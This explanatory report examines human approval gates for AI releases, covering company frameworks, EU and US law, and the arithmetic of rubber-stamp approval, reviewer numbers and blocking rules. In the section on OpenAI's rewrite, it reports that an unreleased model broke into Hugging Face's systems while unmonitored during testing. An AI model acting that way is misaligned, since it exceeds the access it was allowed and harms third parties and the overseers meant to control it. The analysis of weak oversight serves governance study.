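# Human Review Gates for AI Releases: Reviewer Numbers, Recorded Dissent and Rubber-Stamp Approval

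## What a release gate does and when approval becomes a rubber stamp

A release gate is a point at which named people must approve an AI model or system before its developer deploys it, whether to the public or only to the developer's own staff. Companies use gates because a capable model can help a malicious user make a weapon or break into a network, and because a fault is easier to deal with before launch than after. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "deployment decision protocols" for the rules that determine whether, how and under what conditions a system is deployed. Outsiders know a little about how companies apply such rules to public launches but far less about internal launches, and some researchers suspect that governance of those internal decisions is largely absent.

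People at a gate can be reviewers or approvers. A reviewer examines the evidence file, which contains the test results, the risk analysis and a description of the safeguards, and gives a judgment. An approver decides whether the release goes ahead. One person can hold both roles, but reviewers often only advise.

### One release, step by step

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 roughly illustrates the sequence. Its developer, Anthropic, released it with a system card, which is a company's report on a model's tests and safeguards. The evidence behind the launch included automated tests, red teaming (specialists trying to get dangerous help from the model) and uplift trials, which measure how much further people get with the model than without it. In one trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three had only the internet. Outside evaluators, including the research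 group METR, ran their own assessments.

Anthropic's subject experts then wrote up their findings, and the company asked for internal comments. The material went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk and had the final say on how the new model changed the company's latest risk assessment. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts whom a novel chemical or biological weapons program would need, but described this as "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

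So the release came with conditions. Fable 5, the public version, runs behind classifiers, which are automatic filters that detect requests in risky areas such as frontier biology. When they detect one in Anthropic's own apps, an older model answers instead. A less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, was to make its biological capabilities available only to vetted users. The system card is the public record of all this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also provides for an internal record of its periodic risk reports, requiring executives to send the decision and the internal comments to the board and a separate governance body.

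This is recognizably a release gate, with evidence, reviewers, a decision-maker, conditions and a record. Outsiders still can't easily judge how closely anyone examined the evidence. Anthropic describes the order of the steps and names the deciding office, but doesn't say how many people commented or how long they had.

The split between reviewer and approver matters most when the two disagree. At Amazon, senior leadership makes the go/no-go decision after others have evaluated the model, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no clear mention in Amazon's framework of people designated to challenge management. In 2020, the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The reviewers in this case were an external advisory group, which had no power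 to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

### Approving a release and approving a single action

Much of the measured evidence on human approval comes from people approving single outputs or actions of a system already in use, rather than its release. For example, a programmer lets an AI agent run one command or accepts one AI-written change to a codebase. The EDPS distinguishes this real-time oversight from oversight before deployment, and devotes its guidance to real-time oversight.

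Release approvers make few decisions, each backed by extensive documentation, while a developer supervising an agent may make hundreds a day, alone and in the middle of other work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approval of each output turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows, and considers it inherently impossible to approve every action by a long-running agent.

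Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people notice dangerous permission requests from the company's programming agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to approve a plainly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. Anthropic was arguing for replacing such requests with an automatic check. Real developers may do better, because testers in a practice environment had less to lose than developers working on their own code.

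The same article also gives a reason not to apply that figure to a release committee. Ordinary Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Many of those rejections must come from users wanting something different rather than spotting a danger, but people still push back much more often when they review a whole plan.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote about 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. This could mean that reviewers scrutinized the code less or that the code improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct way to measure code quality over time.

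The mechanism in these studies, that people look less carefully after seeing one acceptable case after another, plausibly applies to release review, but the rates do not. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that a gate needs testing in its own domain, and notes that code reviewers have unusually good access to what they judge, since they can inspect the exact change, run tests and delay the merge. Someone reviewing a whole model cannot inspect its behavior line by line, so a release committee may have a harder job than a code reviewer, even if it has more time.

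### What makes an approval a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is an approval that the approvers would have given whatever the evidence file showed. Nobody sees what they would have done with a worse file, so it helps to define a rubber-stamp gate as one where approvers are as likely to approve a release with a serious defect as a sound one.

Suppose 5% of the releases reaching a gate have a serious defect, and the approvers approve 95% of the sound releases and 40% of the defective ones. Out of 10,000 releases, they approve 9,025 sound ones and 200 defective ones, so about 2.2% of approved releases are defective. If they instead approve 98% of both kinds, they approve 9,310 sound releases and 490 defective ones, so 5% of approved releases are defective, the same share as before review.

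Approval multiplies the odds that a release is defective by the ratio of the chance of approving a defective release to the chance of approving a sound one. At the first gate, this ratio is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, so the odds fall from 1 defective release for every 19 sound ones to roughly 1 for every 45. At a rubber-stamp gate, the ratio is 1, so the odds don't change.

| Hypothetical gate | Defective before review | Sound releases approved | Defective releases approved | Overall approval rate | Defective among approved |
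|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers who discriminate | 5% | 95% | 40% | 92.3% | 2.2% |
| Rubber stamp | 5% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 5% |
| Coin toss | 5% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Approvers who discriminate, after strong earlier checks | 0.5% | 99.5% | 40% | 99.2% | 0.2% |

The table includes the coin toss because it blocks half of all releases and still provides no oversight. Strictness alone does not help; the approvers have to be stricter with defective releases than with sound ones. Even approvers who do this can block more sound releases than defective ones. At the first gate, they stop 300 defective releases out of 10,000 but also hold back 475 sound ones.

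The same arithmetic can be applied roughly to the Claude Code experiment. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and ordinary users approve 97% of all requests. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 0.89, which is close to a rubber stamp. The figure is only indicative because the two groups are different people in different conditions.

### Why approval rates settle so little

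A company knows its overall approval rate but usually not the two probabilities, because it does not know which releases were defective unless it planted known faults. The overall rate is a poor substitute. In the last row of the table, earlier tests have already removed most of the defective releases, so the approvers pass 99.2% of what reaches them even though they stop 60% of the defective ones. Approvers who passed 99.2% of releases whether or not they were defective would have the same approval rate.

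Short histories make this worse. If each release is an independent case, the discriminating approvers in the first row would approve twelve consecutive releases about 38% of the time, and the rubber stampers in the second row about 78% of the time. A year of monthly launches without a refusal should therefore only about double the odds an outsider gives to rubber-stamping.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which critics have called a rubber stamp, is a useful comparison because someone counted the changes made before its final decisions. The court rules in secret on government requests to watch suspected spies and terrorists. It approves over 99% of submissions, the legal site Lawfare noted in reporting an October 2013 letter to Congress from the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton. Walton wrote that the government alters or withholds many applications before final submission,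 often after hearing that a judge would not approve. From July through September 2013, 24.4% of matters submitted underwent substantive changes, excluding typo corrections, because of the court's questions or actions. A later presiding judge, James Boasberg, said judges require agencies to modify or pare back about one in five applications, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*.

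These numbers come from judges defending their own court, and modified requests still count as granted. But the numbers show that the approval rate depends on where counting starts. The Department of Justice's report for 2025 counts final, filed applications, while the courts' administrative office counts proposed ones. AI launches have the same problem. If a team postpones a model after a reviewer's private warning and comes back with better safeguards, the log contains one more approval and no refusal.

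A short meeting is just as ambiguous, because a lighter review can be reasonable for a minor release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company may skip laborious tests such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. That makes sense as long as someone has checked that the model really is minor. The scrutiny that matters then happens before the meeting, when someone classifies the release as minor, and a careless classification would make the meeting worthless.

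A fast approval is strong evidence of a rubber stamp when it is clear what the approver did not check. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers who approved the outputs of AI-assisted military targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. They used the time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the target. These officers were approving single outputs, not releases, but in both cases what the approver checked is more informative than how long the check took.

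A unanimous vote can mean that the release was plainly sound, that people's concerns had already been resolved in discussion, or that nobody wanted to speak up. How much repeated unanimous votes show depends on how independent the reviewers are.

Frequent objections do not prove that a review gate is working. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at rejection and correction rates, the reasons for rejection and the time reviewers spend, but cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean oversight is good. Someone also has to read individual cases.

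### Oversight that exists only in form

Several recent works describe the same failure under different names. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, contrasts ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, with substantive review, in which people question the evidence and the reasoning. Jarmak calls it "compliance theater", a control that satisfies the policy on paper but does nothing about the risk it names.

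Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) give the fullest account in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They define "fictional human oversight" as an arrangement that looks like human supervision but in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment. They say this capacity requires expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organization. They want companies to test for these things instead of pointing to a human somewhere in the workflow. Their article is a perspective piece, so it doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

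Fictional oversight and rubber-stamping overlap, but fictional oversight concerns the conditions reviewers work under, while rubber-stamping concerns how informative their approval is. Well-resourced reviewers can still pass defective releases as readily as sound ones if they all miss the same thing. Approval can also be a rubber stamp when conscientious reviewers find a serious defect and write it up clearly, if the approver has already decided to launch and ignores them.

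Jarmak found a more mundane version in their own approval queue, which was built to reserve certain decisions for humans. Some components were missing, and scripts could bypass the step where they should have waited for a person. An audit of the policy document alone would have passed the queue.

Whether a release gate separates sound releases from defective ones depends on details that someone can check: how many reviewers there are, whether they would miss the same things, how much time they get, whether they are willing to object, what happens to objections in the record, and whether an objection can stop the launch. A gate that looks good on all of these may still fail to catch defects, so it also needs testing.

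## Who approves an AI release under company policies and the law

At the largest AI developers, the chief executive or a few senior executives usually approve a release, and the other people who read the evidence file mostly advise. OpenAI and Anthropic have published procedures detailed enough to follow step by step. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have published much less. The European Union and California require developers to have a procedure and describe it, and New York will do so from January 2027, but all three largely let companies choose the approvers.

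### OpenAI's advisory group and its chief executive

The main document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers models that could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to some systems that only its own staff use.

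The reviewers are OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear.

For each covered model, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The group reads it and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. The group bases this judgment partly on the test scores, and it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study, before deciding.

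If the model crosses the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deployment. Staff describe them in a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur and the safeguards against each, gives evidence that the safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend changes. OpenAI wants any further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

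Under Appendix B of the framework, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so as written, the chair could set the group's position even if most members disagreed. There is no quorum or minimum time for reading the reports.

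The group's recommendation goes to leadership, which makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by withholding its advice.

The CEO can bypass the group even when there is no emergency, and the appendix already gives the group a fast track for urgent cases. The power to bypass has some justification, because a deadlocked committee could delay an urgent fix as easily as a reckless launch. Together, the rules let the CEO choose the reviewers, decline to reappoint them a year later, and overrule or bypass them in the meantime.

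The board is the check on the CEO. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". No rule requires the committee to review a release before launch. Reversing a release after launch can still work if the model runs on OpenAI's own servers, because the company can switch it off, but not once people have downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

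OpenAI keeps a record of the reports the group receives, its decision and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. For major deployments, OpenAI publishes the scope of testing, the results and its reasoning for the decision, with redactions where it considers them necessary. It has no published rule on recording an individual member's objection, or on telling the public when leadership goes against the group. Outsiders would need both pieces of information to tell whether the group's advice ever changes a decision.

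### The rewrite OpenAI announced

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two events prompted the decision. OpenAI had found that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the level above High. During testing, one of its unreleased models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nobody was monitoring that model at the time because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

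A better release committee would probably not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the model. The 2025 framework allows a review during development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage, but a forecast that is too low would not trigger one.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, so Appendix B remains the best public account of its procedure. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but on September 1, 2026, its *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical under the existing framework. Astra was the first model to get that rating.

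OpenAI's most recent description of its process is *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, 2026. A model now needs a safety review to advance between stages, from research through internal use to public release. The resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the board committee's oversight. Under Appendix B, the group reviews every covered deployment, so "may" could mean the group now has a smaller role, or it could be loose wording in a post for general readers. Only the rewritten framework will settle it.

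There is also some doubt about who prepares the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. The wording of Appendix B would be the same either way, but the advisory group can judge only what the evidence file contains.

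### Anthropic's two approvers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026. Its fullest approval process applies to the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which covers all of the company's public models and some internal ones. A new release doesn't automatically trigger a new report.

As with Fable 5, internal experts write the assessment and staff comment on it. The company asks staff to look in particular for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. It usually also consults trusted outsiders. The assessment and the feedback go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment and development plans.

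After approving the report, the two send it to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect part of the board. The two also send the internal feedback, so staff criticism reaches people above the CEO, which OpenAI's procedure does not guarantee. But the board and the Trust receive that criticism after the decision and do not have to respond to it.

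Requiring two approvers is better than requiring one only if either can refuse. The policy requires the CEO and the officer to decide jointly but has no rule for what happens if they disagree. It also does not specify who appoints the officer, described only as "a designated member of staff". An officer whom the CEO could replace at will would find it harder to refuse.

Individual releases between reports have lighter requirements. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic must also publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. If a model in internal use poses a comparable increase in risk, Anthropic has 30 days after identifying the increase to publish the analysis, so the model may already be in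 use before the analysis appears.

A modest upgrade can wait much longer, about seven months, to appear in a Risk Report. This would happen if Anthropic released it the day after a report's coverage date, which can fall up to 30 days before publication, and published the next report six months after that one. The public would still get a system card at launch, but until then the board and the Trust would not have received the full package of report and staff criticism for that model.

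The policy also requires each Risk Report to discuss decisions since the previous one to deploy covered models internally, including how the company made them and whether they still appear reasonable given what it has learned since. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also has sections on the review process before internal deployment and on Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment.

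### When competitors' risks are part of the argument

The policy's strictest approval rule requires both the board and the Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a release adds little danger because of the risks other developers already impose. If rivals already sell a model that can help attackers break into networks, for instance, a similar model from Anthropic might change little even if the absolute danger is high.

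A stricter gate makes sense when marginal risk plays a major role in a release decision, because the marginal-risk argument is tempting and every developer can use it at once. The weakness is that there is no rule on who decides when marginal risk plays a major role. Presumably the CEO and the officer who would otherwise have the final say decide this, and they could avoid the stricter gate by concluding that the absolute risk is low.

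OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but its conditions are different. It must first conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The same approver still makes the decision.

### Outside review and the yearly audit

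Anthropic shares the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. One purpose is to let employees object if the public version leaves out too much.

Outsiders must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model (one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research) and its public version omits information that readers need to judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request an outside review at any time. It gained this power in April 2026, along with the power to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. Reviewing organizations may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there.

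Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. In the ordinary process, they therefore start after the CEO and the officer have approved, which limits what their review can change. Anthropic wants to move toward finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust do theirs, but has not made that a requirement.

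One example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, the evaluation group that also tested Claude Fable 5, a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. The review appeared on November 5, more than two months after the report. It informed the public and perhaps the next decision, but came too late to affect the report's approval.

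The threshold for mandatory review has since become harder to interpret. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the filing concerns the company's trajectory, while the card covers a single model.

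The difference does matter for outside review, because the duty applies to reports that cover a model which has crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, a company could meet the threshold through its expectations and still have no model that triggers the duty. On a broader reading, the threshold concerns the pace of research, so meeting it should bring in the models that drive that pace. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on interpreting the policy and is also one of the two approvers.

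About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside firm to check whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. This audit could reveal that Anthropic didn't ask staff for feedback or sent nothing to the Trust. It doesn't assess whether the decisions were sound, so it could not detect a rubber-stamp approval that followed every step.

Companies can also change their own approval rules. Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company went through five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, some with only minor edits. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides, so the person the procedure is supposed to constrain can rewrite it, though the board can reverse the decision.

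### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The other five companies' rules are shorter. The versions described here all date from 2025, and later revisions may differ.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to a formal gate. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, developers write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company makes the model generally available only after an appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The September version extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The February 2025 version named several councils that might give approval, including an AGI Safety Council. The framework doesn't specify how members are chosen or how they vote.

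Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives the release decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance program, or their delegates. They receive the capability assessment and a recommendation, which must include reasons why the model's risk is low enough after safeguards and why the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft also mentions internal audit and board oversight, but as part of its general corporate governance.

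Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), research or product teams review the remaining risk. A multidisciplinary group of reviewers joins them as needed, so a release could reach the leadership team without that group having seen it. The leadership team then approves the release, asks for more information or requires more safeguards.

At Amazon, senior leadership decides whether to release a model. Evaluators report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice president for the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The senior vice president has an interest in launching. The chief security officer might counter that interest, but Amazon's framework gives that officer no separate power to block a release.

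xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) relies more on numbers. It sets limits on benchmark results, such as a maximum rate of dishonest answers on one test, and assigns "risk owners" to particular risks. It doesn't name the person or body that approves a release. A numerical limit has the advantage that nobody can talk it away in a meeting, provided someone is obliged to enforce it and the benchmark measures the danger that matters.

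In the table, "no rule" means that the published document contains no provision on the point. The company may have one internally.

| Company and version | Approvers | Quorum | Who appoints | Blocking rule | Minimum review time | Record of dissent | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | CEO or delegate | No rule | Leadership appoints the reviewers and their chair | None; reviewers advise, board may reverse | No rule | Group's decision and reasoning; no rule on individual objections | Results and reasoning for major deployments |
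| Anthropic, July 2026 | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer; also board and Trust if marginal risk is important | No rule | No rule for the officer; Trust approves outside reviewers | Board or Trust can block in marginal-risk cases; no rule if CEO and officer disagree | No rule; outside reviewers get 30 days | Staff feedback goes to board and Trust | Redacted Risk Report every 3–6 months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Appropriate governance body | No rule | No rule | Body must find the safety case adequate; no voting rule | No rule | No rule | Model documentation |
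| Microsoft, February 2025 | Executive officers or delegates | No rule | No rule | None; reviewers advise | No rule | No rule | Model documentation |
| Meta, February 2025 | Leadership team | No rule | No rule | None; reviewers advise | No rule | No rule | Model documentation |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Senior leadership | No rule | No rule | None; reviewers advise | No rule | No rule | Model documentation |
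| xAI, August 2025 | No approver named | No rule | No rule | Benchmark limits; no voting rule | No rule | No rule | Some evaluation results |

The quorum and review-time columns are almost empty. One executive could make the decision in ten minutes with no reviewer present and not break any of these companies' published rules on quorum or review time, although doing so might break other rules, such as Anthropic's requirement to collect feedback first. Outsiders therefore cannot hold a company to any standard on these points, though the empty cells don't prove that reviews are hasty.

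Minor updates need less review, so a single minimum number of reviewers for every release would make little sense. A company could set a different minimum for each class of release, but none of the seven has publicly done so.

### Review boards in other industries

Internal review boards for algorithms existed before AI companies wrote these frameworks, mostly for systems that score loans or support medical decisions. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Emily Hadley, Alan Blatecky and Megan Comfort interviewed 17 technical contributors from companies, government, universities and nonprofits about how their organizations governed AI.

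The researchers found robust model governance in finance, as they expected, and also extensive review in health organizations, some of which had boards dedicated to algorithms. They concluded that the ethics committees that oversee research on human subjects are not enough on their own to govern algorithms, and that dedicated boards are among the more effective approaches.

The interviews suggested that success depended on support from leadership and integration with the organization's existing regulatory processes. Financial pressure was the greatest obstacle. When an AI company's CEO approves releases, leadership is involved by design, but the CEO also faces the financial pressure. Banks and hospitals had regulators and compliance departments long before they had AI, so their boards could build on existing oversight processes that AI developers are still creating.

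The study is better evidence on how to set up a board than on how much protection one provides. Its seventeen interviews can show how boards work and what people inside organizations think of them, but not how many defective systems the boards stopped. People who agree to discuss responsible AI may also come from organizations that take it more seriously than most.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules with fines since August 2, 2026. Developers that put a model on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. The Act places additional duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published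 in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

The safety and security chapter covers internal decisions in more detail than either American law. A signatory must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and may proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks meet them. In a report to the EU's AI Office, it must justify that conclusion, state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders had any input.

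The Code also requires companies to divide responsibility for risk among people who oversee the process, own each risk, monitor the work, and provide assurance that it is adequate. A company can meet this requirement by, for example, giving oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Most published company procedures lack this separation. The Code does not require the monitoring executive to have a veto over a launch.

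OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* fits these duties into a procedure the company already had. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and, where available and appropriate, outside experts. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk. The framework contains no rule on whether that board could stop a European launch that the CEO in California had approved. It refers readers to Appendix B for more detail on deployment governance.

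The two documents don't cover the same risks. The governance framework covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, while OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025. So OpenAI relies on a review gate it designed for larger and partly different disasters. The advisory group may well consider smaller disasters too, but Appendix B does not require it to.

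### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards as part of a decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the internal governance practices that make sure people follow this process. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This requirement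 may be the law's most useful contribution to oversight of release gates because outsiders know so little about internal launches, although the summaries don't go to the public.

SB 53 does not list who must approve a release or set a blocking rule, quorum or review period. A company could comply by letting one executive decide alone, as long as its published framework described this accurately and the company followed it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its published framework. Unfortunately, this gives companies an incentive to make vague promises. A company that promises a two-week review by five people can break the law by holding a one-week review, but a violation would be much harder to prove if it had promised only "appropriate review".

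New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 removed that prohibition and made the law similar to California's, centered on a published framework. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The New York law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Both laws let the company decide who approves a release and what powers those people have.

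Legislators have in effect made the companies' own documents part of the law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve such documents on 65 criteria, partly because new legislation increasingly treats them as a way to hold developers to account. But a company can choose which of its documents to submit. OpenAI's framework under California law is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, while OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* only refers readers to Appendix B, so it is uncertain whether California could penalize OpenAI for bypassing a step in that appendix.

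Anthropic separates company policy from law more clearly. It calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The approval by the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the package for the Trust and the 200 readers are therefore promises in a voluntary policy, and may not be enforceable under state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints about the company are listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic's legal commitments are weakest on internal deployment, which is also what outsiders can see least. His list also includes a draft federal bill Anthropic shared with Congress that would override significant parts of state law.

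## How many reviewers a gate needs

None of the seven developers' published rules sets a minimum number of reviewers for a release. A sensible minimum depends on the probability p that one reviewer, working alone, spots a serious defect in the evidence file. If reviewers are independent, meaning that one person's miss makes another's no more or less likely, all n of them miss the defect with probability (1 - p)^n, and at least one spots it with probability 1 - (1 - p)^n.

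With p = 0.3, one reviewer catches 30% of defects, two together catch 51% and five catch 83%. Catching more than 95% takes nine reviewers. The 30% is only an illustration, and the number of reviewers needed depends heavily on it. Five reviewers would catch 52% of defects if each caught 13.6%, the share of testers who noticed the dangerous command in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment.

### How many objections it takes to stop a release

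A reviewer who spots a defect can stop the release only if the blocking rule gives their objection enough weight. In the table, each reviewer independently objects to 30% of defective releases and 5% of sound ones, and 5% of releases are defective before review.

| Reviewers | Objections needed to block | Defective releases stopped | Sound releases stopped | Defective among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
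| 1 | 1 | 30% | 5% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 23% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 2 | 47% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 3 (majority) | 16% | 0.1% | 4.2% |

If three of the five reviewers must object to block a release, the panel stops only 16% of defective releases, about half as many as one reviewer with the power to block would stop alone. In most of the seven companies, reviewers can only advise, so the 83% there is only the chance that the approver hears about the defect.

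If one objection can block a launch, a company with twelve launches a year would hold back two or three sound ones. That is tolerable if an objection adds a few days of testing, but much less so if it delays the launch by months.

Whether one objection should be enough to block a release also depends on how bad the defect would be. Out of 10,000 releases, a one-objection rule stops 180 more defective ones than a two-objection rule, but it also holds back 1,934 more sound ones. The one-objection rule is therefore better if releasing a defective model does more than about eleven times as much harm as holding back a sound one. That is easily true of a model that helps novices make a biological weapon, but not of one that has become slightly worse at French. A company could reasonably let one reviewer block a release over a catastrophic risk and require two or three objections for anything else.

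### Majority votes and the jury theorem

The majority rule's poor results may seem surprising given a famous theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to groups choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. If each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching certainty. If each voter has a worse than even chance, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, so a single person is best.

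Reviewers who spot 30% of defects are wrong more often than right when a release is defective. A majority vote among three such reviewers stops 22% of defective releases, among five 16%, and among eleven 8%.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this. Each of these reviewers gives the right verdict on about 92% of all releases, because most releases are sound and reviewers usually approve those. A majority of five is right about 96% of the time, but someone who approved every release without reading anything would be right 95% of the time. The majority's higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the theorem is at work.

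Requiring everyone's approval means one objection can block a release, and this rule has a different weakness. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* summarizes Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 1998 result as showing that requiring unanimity to convict is a bad rule that convicts the innocent. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror who thinks this through will treat the others' agreement as evidence of guilt, and may vote to convict despite private doubts.

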